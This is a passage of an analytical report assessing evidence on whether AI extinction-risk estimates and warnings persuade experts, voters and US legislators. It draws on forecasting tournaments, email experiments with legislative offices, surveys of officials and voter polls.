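The randomised part of the survey gives more direct but limited evidence. Experts' views moved slightly toward concern after they read one of three warnings or the baseline article, but not significantly. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. It also tested only the effect of reading a short excerpt, which is a poor substitute for learning a field.

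The 2023 follow-up gives a better reason to doubt that ignorance is the main obstacle. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and learned the main arguments well enough to summarise them, but remained sceptical. At Harvard, too, people who had heard more about AI risk did not start with higher estimates.

### Are informed people up to date or entrenched?

People who already know the evidence *should* change their minds less. Suppose that a newcomer's view rests on four considerations and an expert's on 99, all of equal weight, and that both put the risk at 50%. They then hear a speaker argue for 95%, and each counts the talk as one more consideration. The newcomer moves a fifth of the way, to 59%, and the expert moves a hundredth of the way, to 50.45%. On the Harvard survey, the expert would seem not to have moved. An expert who had heard the whole argument before would have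 no reason to move at all.

This explanation works well for a single talk, but less well for the tournament. If superforecasters and experts had considered each other equally well informed and sensible, they should have treated their disagreement as evidence and moved closer together. Each side must have trusted its own judgement more than the other's, which may or may not have been justified.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, tentatively attribute the lack of change in participants' views to entrenchment. They argue that it would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm their views, which is easier to do when nobody will soon find out who was right. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme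 forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

This evidence mostly concerns the worried side, and it also has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2045 can agree with everyone else about 2024. The superforecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress, so they may also have been too attached to their own assumptions.

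The best evidence that views were not completely entrenched is that some people changed their estimates in response to events. Concerned participants lowered theirs in 2023 as governments began to respond to AI, and the sceptics said a demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise theirs. But people may not react as they predict. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that a sceptic might decide that an alarming test result had met the criteria only on a technicality. The Hugging Face incident, which made future dangers seem plausible to sceptics in Engagious' focus groups, would be a good subject for a follow-up with the superforecasters.

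Well-informed people seem fairly resistant to arguments they already know and more responsive to events. A familiar extinction estimate gives them almost no new information. It may be news to a member of the public, even if a quoted 5% is lower than many people's own guess. An estimate might be more persuasive if it came from someone on the listener's own side who had changed their mind. In the follow-up, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their views by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to be because people would infer that their peers had learned something important than because they would want to conform.

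Campaigners may not need to close the gap in estimates. Several sceptics in the follow-up considered their own low numbers alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity than to a 25% chance. Rodriguez and Harris also report Karger's guess, which was not a result of the tournament, that people whose estimates differ tenfold might still agree on policies such as making AI companies liable for harm.

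## What can the evidence say about persuading legislators?

In the most relevant experiment, US state legislative offices paid more attention to emails about AI that contained a story or expert information. But the experiment did not test messages about extinction, and it measured clicks and webinar sign-ups rather than beliefs or votes, so it can't show whether extinction estimates persuade legislators. Campaigners could also try to reach legislators through voters, but most voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction don't rank AI among their top issues.

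### An email experiment on 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe how they worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank in late 2021 to email about 7,300 state legislators. Each office received one of six emails, assigned at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI. The emails combined one of two frames, technological competition or ethics, with one of three kinds of content:

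- **A narrative**, such as the growing rivalry between the United States and China, or the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition.
- **Expert information**, meaning neutral facts about AI and a fact sheet.
- **Background on the think tank** and a link to its website, which served as the control.

Schiff and Schiff measured whether offices clicked on the links and whether they registered for or attended the webinar. Their preregistered paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that narratives increased engagement by 34% over the control and expert information by 28%. The ethical frame engaged offices as much as the economic one, regardless of the legislator's party.

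These are relative increases. If, hypothetically, 5% of the control group had engaged, the narratives would have raised this to 6.7% and the expert information to 6.4%. A study would need more than 100,000 offices per group to reliably detect a difference that small. Even if 20% of the control group had engaged, it would need about 21,000 per group, nearly three times the total number of offices in the experiment. It is fair to conclude that narratives and expert information worked about equally well, but the experiment could not rule out a modest advantage for either.

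The emails also linked to different things, which weakens the comparison with the control group. Offices in that group could click through to an organisation's website, while the others could click on a story or a fact sheet. Some of the extra clicks may have occurred only because people prefer reading about AI to reading about a think tank. Webinar registrations avoid this problem because every email contained the same invitation.

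The "expert information" also differed from a numeric-estimate message because it contained facts about AI rather than experts' opinions about how likely a catastrophe is. The story about Williams described concrete harm to a single victim. An advocate can cite the experiment as evidence that a legislator's office will read such a story, but not as evidence of how the office would react to "10% chance of extinction".

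Schiff and Schiff also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, sponsored a bill or voted differently. A click shows interest, but a legislator who strongly opposes AI regulation might click to see what its supporters are saying. In some offices, an assistant may have clicked rather than the legislator.

The experiment is also five years old. Offices engaged more in states with less experience of AI policy and in better-resourced legislatures. Few states are still new to the subject, so the same emails might attract less attention today. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 alone (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*).

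### Attention is not the same as support

Experiments on other subjects show that a message can succeed on one measure and fail on another. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) describes a trial in which state legislators received emails about adverse childhood experiences. Legislators opened the first email 42.6% more often when it offered economic data for their own state as well as state figures on how common these experiences are. But the local and economic data had no effect on how many clicked on the policy brief or asked to consult the researchers.

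Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that narrative messages meant to build state legislators' support for early childcare policies can instead undermine it. Measuring only clicks would not have revealed this effect.

The effect of a story may also depend on whose it is. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* reports on five randomised trials in which researchers sent fact sheets about substance use to federal and state policymakers with a record of interest in the subject. Policymakers clicked more often when senders told their own stories, but not when they told someone else's. This is consistent with the AI experiment, in which stories about other people did about as well as plain facts.

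If the same holds for extinction, a researcher who describes their own decision to leave an AI company might get more attention than a campaigner who quotes that researcher's estimate. An experiment could test this by having the same researcher send both kinds of email.

Some evidence suggests that expert information can change what legislators believe. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* tested what legislators knew about the fiscal impact of policy proposals. Their beliefs were inaccurate and biased. Receiving expert research made those beliefs more accurate, and the legislators' policy positions then matched them more closely. The legislators largely resembled members of the public in how much they knew and learned.

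That resemblance is a reason to treat experiments on the public as a rough guide to legislators. But experts can settle the cost of a proposal much more easily than the probability of extinction. A legislator who accepts an official cost estimate may have little reason to accept an estimate of extinction risk when other experts put the risk a thousand times lower.

### Why counting supporters doesn't show persuasion

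Groups such as ControlAI brief lawmakers directly on extinction risk. The number of lawmakers who support a group's position after its briefings can't show how many of them the briefings persuaded.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group offers briefings to 600 legislators, 100 accept, and 40 of those later sign a statement about extinction risk. The briefings could have persuaded all 40, or only five if the other 35 would have signed anyway, and the group would report 40 signatures in both cases.

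The first possibility is realistic because legislators choose whether to attend, and those who already worry about AI are more likely to accept. Similarly, people who worried about extinction were more likely to attend the Harvard talk. Comparing legislators who attended with those who declined would therefore overstate the briefing's effect.

News can also inflate the count, because a legislator who attended a briefing in June and signed in late September might have been responding to the researchers' warnings in between. A running total of signatures rarely falls, since few people ask a group to remove their name when they lose interest.

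A group could get better evidence by briefing a randomly chosen 50 of the 100 willing legislators this month and the other 50 in three months, and asking all 100 to sign before the second round begins. With so few legislators, it could reliably detect only a difference in signing rates of about 28 percentage points or more, but that would still be more informative than a list of those who signed.

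Adam Zelizer designed an experiment that drew many observations from a small number of legislators. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and meeting about 75 legislators. Zelizer had prepared briefings on 16 real bills and randomly chose four for each legislator, which gave about 300 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and about 900 without. Because the same legislators are in both groups, their general enthusiasm for legislation can't explain any greater support for the bills they were briefed on.

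The interview introduces Zelizer's work as an optimistic account of lawmakers, and its title suggests that they respond to information. But the briefings came from a caucus inside the legislature, and legislators may not listen as closely to an outside campaign. Legislators also talk to each other. If those who attend a briefing pass on what they learned, the others will change their views too, and the experiment will underestimate the briefings' effect.

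An advocate with several AI bills could copy this design, but would still need two versions of each briefing, with and without the quoted probability, to isolate its effect.

Some briefings don't involve extinction. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports that the nonprofit CivAI showed California legislative staff how criminals could use AI to produce phishing emails, compromising deepfakes and fake news articles. Demonstrations like this may be more convincing than an expert's judgement because staff can see the dangers for themselves, but measuring their effect requires a comparison group, just as it does for a speech.

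### There are too few legislators to detect small differences

A campaigner comparing two messages can recruit more members of the public to detect a smaller difference, but Congress has only 535 members. Even if all of them took part in an experiment with two equal groups, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.24 standard deviations, or 12 percentage points on a question that splits them evenly. That is about twice the effect that the risk article in the *Science Communication* experiment had on the public's views about regulation.

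Few state legislators answer surveys. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed 7,355 of them and received 129 responses, a rate of about 2%. An experiment with 129 people could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more.

If researchers asked for opinions only after the message, they would need about 12,560 people to detect a 0.05 standard deviation advantage for citing a numerical estimate over a plain warning. The United States has fewer state legislators than that. Researchers therefore have good reason to measure clicks, which don't require a survey, and to run the most precise comparisons on the public. The limited number of legislators also means that advocates may never know exactly which wording works best on them.

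### What local officials thought about AI

Surveys of officials can show how much they already worry, which affects how much a message could change their views. These surveys are descriptive, so they can't show what would persuade anyone.

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and a different sample of 504 in May and June 2023. The officials served counties, towns and cities across the United States, and their views may differ from those of state or federal legislators.

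| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| Expected AI to have a negative overall effect on the country by 2100 | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is far too large to be chance. But ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and the second took place around the time the Center for AI Safety published its statement about extinction. The surveys can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of seeing what the new systems could do.

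The officials' views on specific effects of AI changed much less. Across the two surveys, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 56% a higher chance of war between great powers. In the main analysis, none of these expectations changed significantly between the two years. Officials may have become more willing to regulate without becoming more worried about any particular danger, perhaps because they felt they now needed a position on AI. None of the questions was about extinction.

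Of the officials, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. In this respect, they were probably more like the newcomers at the Harvard talk than the experts and superforecasters who barely changed their estimates. Legislators can have considerable power over policy without having heard the main arguments, so they might be easier to persuade than AI researchers. Many officials have probably learned more about AI since 2023.

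The survey also included a small experiment. Hatz and colleagues asked a randomly chosen group of officials to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might be alive in 2100. They then asked all the officials whether AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 would be positive or negative.

Officials who had thought about the children were slightly more optimistic, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, but this could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 points more pessimistic to 0.27 points more optimistic, so the prompt probably didn't make officials noticeably more worried. Advocates who invoke future generations can't count on the thought alone to alarm people, although this prompt, unlike an extinction warning, mentioned no danger from AI.

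### Legislators can agree on the danger and disagree on the law

Most of the 129 state legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues surveyed in late 2021 and early 2022 also supported action. Given two views to choose between, 73% chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern over the view that its benefits for innovation are tremendous and its risks easy to address. Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) gave similar answers, and 65% of all respondents wanted to start regulating immediately rather than wait. The response rate was low, so those who replied may have been unusually interested in AI.

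The parties differed more about what to do. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, but only 38% of Republicans did. Most Republicans preferred less formal oversight. Hatz and colleagues also found that Democratic and Republican local officials expected similar effects from AI but disagreed about policy.

A legislator who becomes more worried about extinction may not support a strict law. A Republican who accepts a 10% estimate of extinction risk could still object to a new federal agency, and might prefer voluntary testing or more research. Evidence that a message raised concern therefore doesn't show whether it won a vote.

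Jacobson and colleagues also examined how four AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022, and their case studies suggest that the way advocates define a problem can determine whether a bill becomes partisan. In Idaho, supporters of a bill on algorithms that assess defendants before trial first argued that the algorithms could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the bill's Republican sponsor emphasised transparency instead and dropped the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

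In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing set consumer and civil rights groups against insurers. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics testified in favour of restricting facial recognition, and that bill won more Republican support. Their testimony may have helped, but the first bill regulated private insurers and the second restricted police and public schools, so the comparison can't isolate the academics' influence.

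Jacobson and colleagues conclude that a problem is more likely to win support from both parties if it seems new than if it extends an old dispute, such as one about racial justice. That could favour extinction warnings, because neither party had an established position on extinction from AI in 2021. This advantage may not have lasted, because by 2026 President Trump had publicly dismissed the warnings and liberals had become much more worried than conservatives.

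The survey offers advocates some guidance on whom to quote. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did as a source to listen to on AI, but both parties ranked academics and think tanks second out of seven sources on ethical and social questions. An estimate from a university researcher might therefore be acceptable to both parties, while one from an executive might appeal mainly to Republicans. However, legislators may not be persuaded by a source they are willing to listen to, and they answered the survey before AI executives became well known for warning about their own products.

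### Voters who expect extinction rarely treat AI as a priority

A message might also influence legislators indirectly, by persuading voters whose support they want. For this to work, voters have to care enough about AI to reward or punish politicians for their positions on it.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

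These figures imply that about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue. About 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). The difference is small enough to be due to rounding or chance.

So even voters who expect AI to end humanity are hardly more likely than others to treat it as a priority. If the two-point gap were real and caused entirely by their belief in extinction, convincing another 10% of voters that extinction was likely would raise the share who named AI by only about 0.2 points.

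This seems strange if people mean what they say. Some may think extinction is centuries away, or that no politician can prevent it. Others may have agreed that it was "likely" without thinking much about it. Jain suggests that the danger remains theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. That would fit the Seismic Foundation's finding that people rank messages about jobs and children above extinction warnings.

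People's priorities can also change faster than a poll suggests. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened. A serious AI accident could make AI a top issue far more quickly than any message. The Argument's poll also predates the September warnings, and the September polls on extinction can't show whether AI's ranking has changed since then, because they measured how worried people were, not how they ranked AI against other problems.

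Low salience isn't necessarily bad for advocates. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) cites a theory that officials and industry insiders tend to settle complex issues that few voters follow. If that is true of AI, advocates may gain more by persuading a few committee members than by persuading millions of voters. But the companies they want to regulate can lobby the same members.

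### Does Congress pay attention when the public does?

Schiff's study compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. In weeks when the public's tweets about AI were one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets than their usual 6.7, an increase of 22%. When Congress tweeted more, the public's tweets rose by only about 2%. A second model, used to test whether the public's tweets predicted those of Congress in later weeks, also suggested that the public led.

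The link was clearer for some subjects than for others:

| Subject of the public's tweets | Rise in Congress's tweets on the same subject | P value |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation and the economy | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics and social effects | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 3.7% | 0.733 |

These results are too weak to support Schiff's conclusion that policymakers may listen only when the public discusses AI's economic side. The estimates for innovation and ethics differ by about seven percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is about 12 points if the two estimates are independent. The public's tweets about ethics may have influenced Congress just as much as its tweets about innovation, with too few tweets to detect the effect.

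The study is also weak evidence of cause and effect, as Schiff acknowledges. A major news story could have prompted both the public and Congress to tweet about AI. The "public" consisted of people who used the hashtag "#AI", many of whom probably worked in technology. Tweets about AI indicate attention to the subject, but a senator who posts them might want to regulate AI or subsidise it.

*Setting the Agenda for AI*, a 2022 dissertation by Schiff, concluded overall that experts still largely drove the AI agenda and that the public did not appear to shape specific policies. It cites earlier research on 100 policy topics, which found that the general public did not lead Congress's attention, while more attentive groups had a modest influence. This earlier finding fits the idea that a committed minority could matter more than average opinion.

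The evidence is stronger for an earlier step, from news coverage to public discussion. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* describes an experiment in which groups drawn from 48 mostly small media outlets published articles on subjects the researchers had approved, on randomly assigned dates. Over the following week, the articles added about 13,000 Twitter posts in the broad policy area, equal to 63% of a normal day's discussion, or roughly 9% more than usual for the week.

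News stories about extinction estimates could plausibly have a similar effect on discussion of AI. But the experiment measured how much people said, not whether they agreed with the articles. A story about a 10% chance of extinction could increase discussion even if most people mocked the number.

### The steps from a survey result to a law

Several things must change in turn before a message to voters leads to a law. Randomised experiments provide evidence for some of these steps, but the experiments on legislators' positions were about subjects other than AI.

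| Step | Best evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Voters become more worried and support regulation | Experiments on extinction warnings | How long the effect lasts, and whether a probability adds anything |
| Voters treat AI as a priority | The poll that Jain reports | Whether any message can raise AI's rank |
| Voters make themselves heard | The British petition trial; the experiment with 48 media outlets | Whether extinction warnings lead people to contact legislators |
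| Legislators pay attention | Schiff and Schiff's emails; the study of tweets | Whether they would respond to extinction estimates |
| Legislators change their position | Zelizer's briefings; expert research on fiscal impact | Whether the same would happen with AI |
| The bill becomes law | Jacobson and colleagues' case studies | Whether any particular message made the difference |

Briefing legislators directly skips the first three steps, which is its main appeal, but the last step remains, and most bills fail there. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, and only 14 became law that year.

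The last step also differs from the others because a small change can have no effect or a decisive one. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100. Persuading three more members passes it if 48 already support it, but not if only 40 do. An advocate with a close bill needs to know how a message affects the few undecided members, and an average over all legislators doesn't measure that. Those members may be harder to persuade than the average legislator, and there are far too few of them for an experiment.
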